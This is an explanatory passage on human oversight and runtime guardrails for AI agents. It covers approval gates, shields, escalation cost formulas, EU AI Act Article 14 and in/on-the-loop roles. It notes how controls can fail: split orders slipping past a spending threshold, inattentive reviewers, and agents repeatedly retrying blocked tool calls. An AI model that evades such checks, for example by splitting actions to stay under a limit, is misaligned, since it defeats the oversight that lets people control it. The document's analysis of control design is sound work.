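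Management duties can also stop an AI system more thoroughly than a runtime check. In another of the department's examples, a fictional retail chain called EcoRetail considers using facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The vendor promises 99% accuracy, which could still mean three wrong identifications among 300 visitors a day. When the chain consults its staff, as guardrail 10 requires, they ask whether the figure holds for everyone and learn that it falls to 95% for some racial groups. EcoRetail decides not to use the technology, which prevents every wrong match, including those that a filter or a reviewer would have missed.

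This broad use of "guardrail" doesn't indicate how a measure works. It covers both keeping records and halting a system, although keeping records alone doesn't stop an action. A customer who hears that the shop follows all ten guardrails learns that someone is accountable for the refund agent, but not whether anyone could stop a wrong refund.

Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents avoids some of this vagueness by listing human checkpoints and technical controls under separate headings. A firm that has only installed software can see that it still has to decide where to put human checkpoints, though the headings don't show whether a given checkpoint works.

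The comparison is somewhat unfair to Australia, because Singapore was writing about agents, whose actions can be paused at a checkpoint. The Australian standard also had to cover systems such as hotel search engines. In the department's example, customers find even a ten-second wait for results too long, so nobody could approve each ranking before it appears. Human control of such a system has to take another form, such as having a person who tests the rankings before launch and can change how the engine produces them.

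## A purchasing agent that must ask above 5,000 euros

A company that has promised the "human control" called for in Australia's standard still needs a control that can stop a particular purchase. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for turning such promises into controls and tries it on an invented company. The company's purchasing agent searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. One company rule requires human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros. That figure is an example and doesn't come from any standard.

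Koch uses "guardrail" in the narrow sense, so his scheme can help classify this rule. Under that scheme, part of the rule is a guardrail and part is a human-in-the-loop control.

### From a goal to a check

Koch separates four things that he thinks people often confuse:

- A *governance objective* is a goal, such as accountability, that comes from a law, a standard or the company's own policy.
- A *technical control* is a mechanism that serves part of the goal, such as an approval gate, restricted credentials or logging.
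- A *runtime guardrail* is a technical control that intervenes while the agent is working, by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action.
- *Assurance evidence*, such as logs and incident reports, shows afterwards which controls existed and whether they ran.

Under this scheme, most of Australia's ten guardrails are governance objectives, and the one on record-keeping calls for assurance evidence. Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework even if its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls.

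To turn an objective into a control, the designer fills in seven fields, which Koch writes as the tuple (ordered list) ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The vendor column below is his own example. The last column applies the same fields to the 5,000-euro rule, with the evidence he lists for it.

| Field | Meaning | Only approved vendors may receive orders | Approval above 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The agent | The agent |
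| x | Kind of action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| r | What the action affects | The vendor's record | The company's money |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The total is above 5,000 euros and nobody has approved it |
| δ | Decision | Allow or deny | Escalate |
| ε | Evidence | A signed record of the decision | An approval token, the requester's identity, the time and a permanent log |
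| o | Accountable owner | Purchasing department | Purchasing department |

The designer then asks whether software can enforce the rule at run time, and Koch offers six criteria as rules of thumb. A rule is a strong candidate if the company must prevent the harm before the action happens, if software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, and if the rule is crisp. It also helps if applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgement, if mistakes are hard to undo, and if a log can show clearly what happened.

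The company in the case study has five requirements, which he rates as follows.

| Requirement | Enforceable at run time? | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | High | A limited vendor directory, plus a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros require human approval | High | An approval gate with a threshold check |
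| The agent may access only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, plus authorisation of specific tools and actions |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | The design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging during the run, storage and replay afterwards |

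The vendor rule is the easiest, because an ID is either on the list or not. The third requirement, that the agent have only purchasing tools and limited credentials, makes it easier still.

Fairness is the hardest requirement. Software could perfectly enforce a rule that no supplier may come first more than three times in a row, but a ranking can obey that rule and still be unfair. Koch wants designers to check whether a control has narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic in this way.

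Koch rates the 5,000-euro rule "high" because the amount is known in advance and the threshold is clear. He does so even though the rule demands a human decision, and he counts human judgement being central to a rule as a sign that software *cannot* enforce it. As with the developer toolkits, though, software can require an approval but cannot ensure that anyone has thought about it.

### One rule, three parts

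Suppose the agent wants to order office chairs for 7,200 euros. The rule then works in three parts:

1. The trigger rule compares 7,200 with 5,000 and sends the order for approval.
2. The gate holds the order until an answer arrives, and then releases or cancels it.
3. A manager judges whether the company needs these chairs, at this price, from this supplier.

Like LangChain's middleware, the trigger rule and the gate are guardrails in the narrow sense, and together they escalate, delay, allow and deny. They also fail in the ways software does. The trigger rule would pass two orders of 3,600 euros each unless it adds up related orders, and Koch's list of things to evaluate includes whether a control accounts for accumulated state. The gate holds only the orders that pass through it, so Koch places such checks where the toolkits do, just before the tool runs.

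The manager's judgement is harder to classify. She allows or denies an order during the run, based on context, and Koch defines a runtime guardrail in the same terms. She would meet that definition if it rested on effects alone.

But Koch's guardrails are a subset of technical controls, and he excludes organisational processes from the term. Her decision also fits his criteria poorly. The relevant fact, such as that there are forty unused chairs in the basement, may not be recorded in any system. There is no precise rule for which chairs are worth buying, and her task is entirely one of judgement. If someone could write such a rule, the company could put it in the software and stop asking her.

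Her mistakes are not a good reason to exclude her, because requiring guardrails to be reliable would exclude many automatic checks too. Koch cites WebGuard, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models without special safeguards caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites.

So the manager performs a guardrail's function but isn't one in the narrow sense. Koch's wording suggests this too, though he doesn't say it explicitly. "Escalate" is one of the decisions a guardrail can make, yet he writes that human escalation "cuts across the stack", meaning that it belongs to no single layer of controls. These statements are consistent if "escalate" refers to the handover, which software carries out, and human escalation refers to where the decision goes. People in his case study also review exceptions to the supplier ranking, which is unrelated to holding an order. His conclusion lists runtime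 guardrails and human escalation as separate places to assign a requirement.

A survey of agent safety, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), makes nearly the same distinction. It counts spending caps among guardrails and treats approval gates as human-in-the-loop oversight, which adds cost and makes the system less responsive. The software compares the chair order with the 5,000 euro threshold in both cases, so the classification depends entirely on whether the order then fails, as it does under a cap, or waits for approval.

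Koch's scheme handles accountability best of the four questions, because he requires every control to have evidence and an owner. But the owner of the rule need not be the person who approves the chairs. The tuple has a field for the decision to escalate but none for the manager's answer or her reasons, and the log shows the same token whether she approves after two seconds or twenty minutes. Koch also sets no time limit, so if nobody acts, the purchase presumably never goes through.

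His paper is a proposal with a worked example, as he acknowledges, and he has not tested it on a real purchasing system.

### Shields, which consult nobody

Robotics has a stricter kind of guardrail with no third part. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attach a *shield* to a system that learns by trial and error. One version of the shield gives the system a list of safe actions before each choice. The other checks the action the system has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

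Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and to limit wear it has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limits, but three seconds of inflow could fill it before the valve is allowed to close, so a filter that checked only the current level would act too late.

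A shield also interferes as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening if and only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for their design, but the proof needs a formal statement of what is safe and a model of how the environment can behave. The guarantee no longer holds if the real valve lets in 3 litres a second and the model doesn't allow for that.

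*SiLR* (2026) notes that classical shields assume a fixed set of actions and need either a backup policy or a model for looking ahead. A purchasing agent that can write any order to any supplier fits these assumptions poorly.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that follow company manuals, such as those for booking travel or buying hardware. A language model translates the manual into logical rules, and software then checks each tool call against them. In the paper's example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights of less than 500 kilometres. It permits business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. When an agent tries to book a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests an economy seat. The suggestion matters because agents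 that received only a refusal often kept repeating the blocked call.

The method helps, but by very different amounts. The share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%, while the same measure for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%. Anand and colleagues also concede that the translation may misstate the manual, especially where a rule is ambiguous. A language model still has to interpret the request and some of the tools' output.

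If the company's rule were "no order above 5,000 euros", a shield of this kind could block the order for the chairs and suggest cheaper ones. It could also require an approval request before the order, much as MENTOR requires a distance check before a booking. The shield would then be acting as a trigger rule and a gate, and someone else would again have to judge the order.

Robots can have both arrangements at once. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail with two gates. The decision gate screens plans and blocks any that are too risky, then requests a new plan or asks the user what she meant. The action gate changes motor commands without asking anyone. When a child walks towards a robot carrying a hot pan, there is no time to request approval, so the action gate slows the robot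 and keeps it a metre away, though 30 centimetres would be enough just to avoid a collision.

Kim and colleagues call the whole arrangement a guardrail, including the part that can consult the user. Their main condition is that nothing can bypass it. The company's gate could meet that condition if every order had to pass through it, even if the manager read the requests carelessly.

Ramnauth and colleagues separate detecting a violation from preventing one. They count a mechanism as a guardrail only if it keeps the system to admissible actions, by making it try again or by switching to a safe fallback. A program that labels an order "suspicious" does not qualify, because it only detects a violation. By this distinction, the manager detects violations and the gate prevents them, so neither is much use without the other.

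The shield has the great advantage of working without human involvement, but it depends on someone having defined "safe" beforehand. That is feasible for a water tank, but the company can't define in advance which large purchases are good, which is why it has the 5,000-euro rule.

### When asking is worth the trouble

An approval gate could hold every order, including one for a box of pens. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that pausing an agent is the easy part, since toolkits supply the pause ready-made, and that the hard part is deciding which actions to stop. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. For any proposed action, let

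- *p* be the chance that the action is harmful
- *L* be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- *B* be the cost of blocking an action that was fine
- *c* be the cost of asking a reviewer
- *m* be the reviewer's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that she approves
- *f* be her false-block rate, the share of good actions that she refuses.

The expected costs of the three options are then:

- Allow: *pL*
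- Block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- Ask: *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Asking always costs *c*. The company also bears the loss when the reviewer misses a harmful action, and the cost of blocking when she mistakenly refuses a harmless one. The best option has the lowest total cost.

This example compares two reviewers, with *L* = 1,000, *B* = 10, *c* = 1 and *f* = 0.05. One misses 40% of harmful actions. The other misses 86.4%, a rate from an experiment on human approval.

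| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Ask, *m* = 0.4 | Ask, *m* = 0.864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 44.7 |

With the first reviewer, asking is cheapest when the chance of harm is between about 0.25% and 2.1%. Below that range the company should let the action through, and above it the company should block the action without asking her. The upper limit is low because she misses four harmful actions in ten, and a missed one costs 1,000, while blocking costs only 10.

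With the second reviewer, asking is never cheapest. To see why, consider the point where a reviewer is most useful, which is where allowing and blocking cost the same. Here that happens at a chance of harm of about 1%, and both options cost 9.9. Asking removes a fraction 1 − *m* − *f* of that cost. For the first reviewer this is 55%, or about 5.4, at a price of 1. For the second it is 8.6%, or about 0.85, which is less than the price. In general, asking can be the best option for some actions only if

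*c* < (1 − *m* − *f*) × *LB* / (*L* + *B*).

All the numbers except the 86.4% are invented, and other values would move the limits. The condition holds for any values, and it means that a sufficiently inattentive reviewer isn't worth consulting about anything, even if her time is cheap.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should decline to classify an input, an option researchers call the *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should decline whenever the probability of the first class is between *c* and 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.2, it should decline when that probability is between 20% and 80%. The three-way rule above reduces to Chow's when both kinds of error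 cost 1 and the reviewer is perfect.

Chow already made the point that asking can be too burdensome. As *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains, declining must carry a smaller penalty than an error, or the system would do better always to answer. The reject option leaves out the person who handles the declined cases. Later work on *learning to defer* includes that person by training a system to make predictions and, at the same time, to choose which cases go to an outside expert.

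Agent designers have arrived at the same three-way division. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe an approval gate that first applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends whatever is left to a person. They sort actions by reversibility and potential damage, so the sorting depends more on the size of the loss than on its probability.

A limit of 5,000 euros does the same, since an order's price is weak evidence of whether it is a mistake but largely determines what a mistake would cost. If one purchase in 2,000 is a mistake that loses its full price, and the other figures are the same as for the first reviewer, now in euros, asking becomes cheaper than allowing at almost exactly 5,000 euros. (The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and Koch doesn't derive his limit from anything.) If mistakes were ten times as common, the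 limit should fall to about 500 euros.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines such a limit with other triggers. Its agent consults a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The budget test and the list of irreversible actions are easy to automate. The chance of success is harder because the agent has to judge itself.

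### Why the inputs are hard to pin down

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well language models make that judgement. Its rule is simpler than the one above because it assumes the reviewer is always right. An agent should ask if its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

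Researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5-mini, decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models differed widely in their willingness to act. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than not at an accuracy of about 53%, while four of the others still preferred to escalate at 90%. Without that information, most of the models overestimated their own accuracy. After training, one small model applied the cost rule almost perfectly when it was given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

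This is an argument for Koch's crude threshold. A fixed limit leaves out a great deal, but it doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of itself.

The reviewer's miss rate is also hard to estimate, because it may rise with the number of requests. Turan models a reviewer who is perfect for her first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, the safest policy was to send her 64% of them, and 42% of the dangerous actions still got through. When she had to review everything, 57% did.

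Turan assumed this decline and didn't measure it in real people, so the result shows what would follow if reviewers tire this way. Lowering the company's limit from 5,000 to 500 euros would add the cost of each new request, and it could also make the manager worse at judging the large orders she already reviews. In the illustration above, a reviewer at Turan's lowest level, with a miss rate of 80%, is worth asking only when the chance of harm is between about 0.75% and 1.05%.

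The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time and, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the wait until she is available, which could easily be the larger part if the manager is on holiday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for errors that spread, as when an agent bases later orders on an earlier wrong one. This can make some review worthwhile even if the harm from a single action is smaller than the cost of checking it. In one of the paper's examples, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is still to review about a fifth of all actions.

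The reviewer in this calculation doesn't have to be a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a similar threshold for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one, which can also be wrong. Just before it answers, the small model should hand the task over if its chance of success is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's chance of success, γ is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is 85%.

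By the cost formula, the company should replace its manager with a model as soon as the model misses fewer bad purchases at the same price. The trigger rule and the gate could stay the same, but the replacement would break the company's rule requiring *human* approval, which the formula does not account for.

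## Human oversight in the EU AI Act, and a causal test for it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, even where a second model would be cheaper than a person or miss fewer errors. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or recognise faces, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside the article. Most of the article's duties fall on the *provider*, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer also has duties.

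### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

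Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), illustrates the need for oversight with a smart insulin pump in a non-binding guide to the article. A faulty device misreads the patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. Under Article 14 the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults such as a bad sensor reading
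- stay aware of automation bias, here the temptation to accept a dose because the earlier ones were right
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safe state matters for a pump, because cutting off a patient's insulin can also be dangerous.

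This is more specific than Australia's guardrail 5, which doesn't mention a stop button. But none of these five abilities requires the system to wait for anyone. A pump that delivers each dose automatically could comply if a prepared person could see what it was doing and stop it in time.

Human oversight (Article 14) is one of several requirements for high-risk systems. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith about a related standard, lists the others that standards must cover, including risk management (Article 9), record-keeping (Article 12), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Australia uses the term "guardrails" for a set of duties similar to what the Act calls requirements. A provider that makes its system more accurate must still make it possible to oversee. But the requirements interact, because Article 14 is aimed particularly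 at risks that remain after the provider has met the others.

Accuracy is also easier to check than oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that auditors can measure accuracy against a threshold and check documentation against a list, but can't easily use either method to tell whether oversight is effective.

EU lawmakers have used the word "guardrails" in the narrow sense. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists "runtime prompt guardrails", refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions as possible safeguards against AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented. That passage doesn't mention human oversight.

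### A duty that does not apply yet

The same law postponed Article 14's duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 until its design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

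The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. Only the standard on quality management was out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It also lists sections on testing for automation bias and on cases where it is not technically possible for people to intervene in real time. Draft international guidance, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), was open for comment until February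 2026.

The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but appears not to have published any on Article 14 so far. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification under the drafts. An employer couldn't take its hiring software out of the high-risk category by having a recruiter confirm every rejection.

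The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. So the practical meaning of "effectively overseen" is largely unsettled for now.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a way to classify human involvement that doesn't depend on metaphors about loops. They ask whether the system's output would occur without the person. Their definitions, slightly simplified, are:

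- A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if the process can never produce an effective output without her contribution. Her role is *constitutive*, and she acts as a gate.
- A person is *on the loop* if the process produces outputs by default, but she can step in to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself. Her role is *corrective*, and she acts as a switch.
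- A person is a *human overseer* if she is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates.

A gate and a switch differ in what happens if nobody acts. Baum and Laux show this with a well-known scale that ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. This single step on the scale changes the person's causal role from gate to switch.

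A gate and a switch can look identical to the person doing the job. Suppose an employee sees a refund request with "approve" and "reject" buttons and a ten-minute countdown. She is a gate if the request lapses when the time runs out, and a switch if the agent then sends the money. A developer could change her role by editing one setting, and she might not notice.

Taken literally, the definitions have some gaps. If either of two employees can approve a refund, neither is necessary, so neither is in the loop. Baum and Laux presumably mean that somebody in that role is necessary. The definitions also don't fit a trigger rule under which small refunds go out automatically and large ones wait for an employee's approval. She is not a gate for refunds as a whole, because the small ones go out without her, and she is not a switch, because the large ones don't go out by default. The definitions fit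 this case only if small and large refunds count as separate processes, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on how one divides up the process.

The test also applies to the developer toolkits. OpenAI's Agents SDK can pause for approval, but when a script supplies that approval, no person is necessary for the output, so the pause alone doesn't put a human in the loop.

### Three ways of being on the loop

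Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of corrective control, which differ in when the person acts. The table shows how these forms and the gate apply to the shop's refund agent.

| Role | What the person does | Effect on today's 180-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each refund | No refund without her |
| On the loop, synchronous | Watches refunds as they happen and can stop them | Goes out unless she stops it |
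| On the loop, asynchronous | Reviews last week's refunds and has the agent adjusted | Already paid; later refunds may change |
| On the loop, anticipatory | Sets a limit in advance and revises it | Software applies her limit |

Control is synchronous if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long the delay. Baum and Laux therefore count periodic review as synchronous "with latency" if it comes before the decisions take effect. Their example, in which decisions are released only after a batch review, seems more like a gate. For the reviewer to be a switch, the shop would have to send out the day's refunds at, say, 6 pm unless she objected.

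Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a real case of asynchronous control. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The project used that feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Their doubt matters for classification because reviewers count as corrective only if their findings can change the system. If nobody had ever used the feedback, the tutors would have been reading logs but would not have been on the loop.

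### One driver, several roles

Baum and Laux's main example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes. The driver is in the loop for lane changes because the car stays in its lane until she agrees.

The same car picks a route to avoid traffic. She can override the route, but if she does nothing the car follows it, so she is on the loop for routing.

The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for her to correct it, so she has no meaningful synchronous control at that moment. But she may be able to adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they engage, perhaps within a range set by law. If so, she has anticipatory control over braking.

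Saying that a car "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative, because the phrase describes a person's role in a particular process, and this driver has three different roles on one journey. A purchasing agent's manager also has three roles if they approve large orders, see small ones on a dashboard and set the limit between them.

### Why a routine click is not oversight

Baum and Laux treat human oversight in the legal sense as a form of being on the loop. An overseer supervises a process from outside, while an approval gate is a step within it. An employee who must approve every refund and does so without looking is in the loop but provides no oversight. Faas and colleagues likewise write that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux add that a prepared person with a working switch may protect people better than a careless one at a gate.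 They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many read Article 22 as requiring only that a human be part of the decision.

The claim that a thoughtless click isn't oversight is convincing, because an overseer must be prepared and able to intervene. This has little to do with gates, since a supervisor asleep in front of a dashboard would fail for much the same reason.

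Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that a person acting as a gate is not, in that role, an overseer. But a trained employee with enough time might read every refund request and reject the bad ones. She would be monitoring the agent and reducing its risks, as their definition of an overseer requires. Her approvals would fail to count as oversight only because Baum and Laux treat oversight as external to the process "by definition".

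Another weakness of their definition of an overseer is that it concerns only what a person is able to do. Read literally, it could cover a trained employee who has plenty of time but approves everything unread. Article 14 is similarly limited, since it requires providers to make effective oversight *possible*. Whether anyone carries it out depends more on the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists duties for deployers that include implementing the oversight measures and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

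The wording of Article 14 does not fully fit the stronger claim either. Its warning about automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that provide recommendations for decisions people make. Suppose hiring software scores applicants and a recruiter decides whom to interview. If the process in question is the scoring, the recruiter is on the loop, because the software produces scores without her and she can disregard them. If it is the invitation to interview, she is in the loop, because nobody gets one until she decides. In both cases, Article 14 requires that she be able to disregard the score.

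AESIA uses a broader concept of oversight too. One of its three approaches is "human participation", the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, although AESIA considers this impossible or undesirable in many cases. Its guide also lists "Human in/on the loop" as a single governance measure. This suggests that officials may not restrict oversight to people on the loop. It doesn't refute Baum and Laux, who write that they are not trying to define the Act's own terms.

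### Setting a limit as a form of human control

A person can exercise anticipatory control by setting a guardrail. Suppose the head of customer service chose the 100-euro limit in the shop's spending filter, a guardrail in the narrow sense. Each month she looks at which refunds the filter blocked and which it let through, and she raises or lowers the limit accordingly. Baum and Laux describe anticipatory control as setting "normative constraints, authorization boundaries, or alignment parameters" in advance. A refund limit is an authorisation boundary, so she is on the loop.

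Human approval is usually classed as a kind of guardrail, as in LangChain's documentation, but here writing a guardrail is a kind of human involvement. The filter still runs automatically, while people set and revise its limit.

Any programmer's choice constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux set three conditions that separate anticipatory control from ordinary design. The person must be shaping a live process, meaning that the provider has already released the system. She must have a particular deployment in mind. Most importantly, she must be able to inspect the results and revise the limit. The head of customer service meets all three conditions. A toolkit developer who permanently builds in the same limit for every customer is doing ordinary design.

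Under the condition about revision, a limit that nobody can change doesn't count as human control, even though it may protect the shop better than one that a manager can raise on a busy afternoon. It is also unclear whether a limit counts if she could revise it but hasn't looked at it for a year.

Baum and Laux argue that only someone with synchronous control can become causally necessary for a particular output. They would say the manager influences the process as a whole. But if she hadn't set the limit, the 180-euro refund would have gone out, so by an ordinary counterfactual test she did help cause this refusal. She seems to differ from a supervisor with a stop button in that she knew nothing about this refund. She can therefore answer for choosing 100 euros, but not for judging this customer's request.

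Setting limits in advance, or anticipatory control, would probably not satisfy Article 14 by itself. Baum and Laux leave open whether a given case counts as oversight, since that depends on whether the person setting the limits meets their definition of an overseer. A preset limit also doesn't give anyone a way to halt a running system. The draft European standard has no category for setting limits in advance, though a retrospective review could lead someone to change a limit. Still, Baum and Laux expect anticipatory control to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for people to follow each decision.

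### The gate inside Article 14

Article 14 itself contains a gate. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor with a list of banned fans. The stadium may not act on the match, for example by turning the visitor away, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

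These two people are in the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions, because a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it is routine. But the Act treats their confirmation as part of human oversight, since the paragraph sets out what the oversight measures ("the measures referred to in paragraph 3") must ensure. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that legal oversight is always a form of being on the loop.

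One reply, from Baum and Laux's paper, is that one person can hold both roles. The driver of the self-driving car is in the loop when she chooses the destination and on the loop when she supervises the driving. In the same way, each verifier is a gate for the stadium's decision to turn the visitor away and an overseer of the face-matching software, which produced its match without her. The Act's wording gives this reply some support. It requires the verifiers to have training and authority, which they would hardly need just to click a button, and it adds the two confirmations to the other oversight measures.

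The reply makes the account consistent, but it leaves out the main thing the fifth paragraph adds. Suppose the stadium instead gave two equally well-trained people the power to veto a match. If both were absent, staff would turn the visitor away by default, whereas under the Act he would get in. His protection in that case comes from the gate, so it seems strange to count only the corrective part of the verifiers' work as oversight.

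This reply also makes the claim hard to argue against, because one can describe any careful gatekeeper as also being an overseer. The claim then looks more like a choice of vocabulary than a finding about the law. The vocabulary can still be useful for getting designers to ask whether gatekeepers are also in a position to doubt the system.

Baum and Laux recognise that combining the roles creates a problem: someone whose action the process needs becomes part of it, and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Conflicts of interest and automation bias add to the risk. Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside an AI system from people whose judgement depends on how the system presents the world. A verifier who compares the two faces herself is better placed to catch an error than one who has learned to see a likeness wherever the software reports one.

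The requirement of *separate* verification helps with this. If each verifier misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16%. If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 40%. Adding a second verifier helps much less when both are careless. Two people who each missed 86.4%, the rate from the approval experiment used in the purchasing example, would still confirm about 75% of false matches together, even if their errors were independent.

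When one person has to fill both roles, Baum and Laux suggest having a structurally independent person review overall patterns, such as how often the stadium's verifiers confirm matches that turn out to be wrong. They also suggest designing the system to reveal when the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The draft standard's section on biometric identification covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which would enforce the gate in software, and separately covers mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

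The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The other requirements of Article 14 still apply. Police might therefore arrest a suspect on a biometric match that two people have not checked, even though a stadium might need that check before turning away a football fan.

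## The SCHUFA credit score and what a human decision-maker adds

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The leading case on it began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy people are. SCHUFA calculates a *score*, the probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. It does this by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as others in the group did.

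OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection authority declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

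On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22.

### Why the score was already a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

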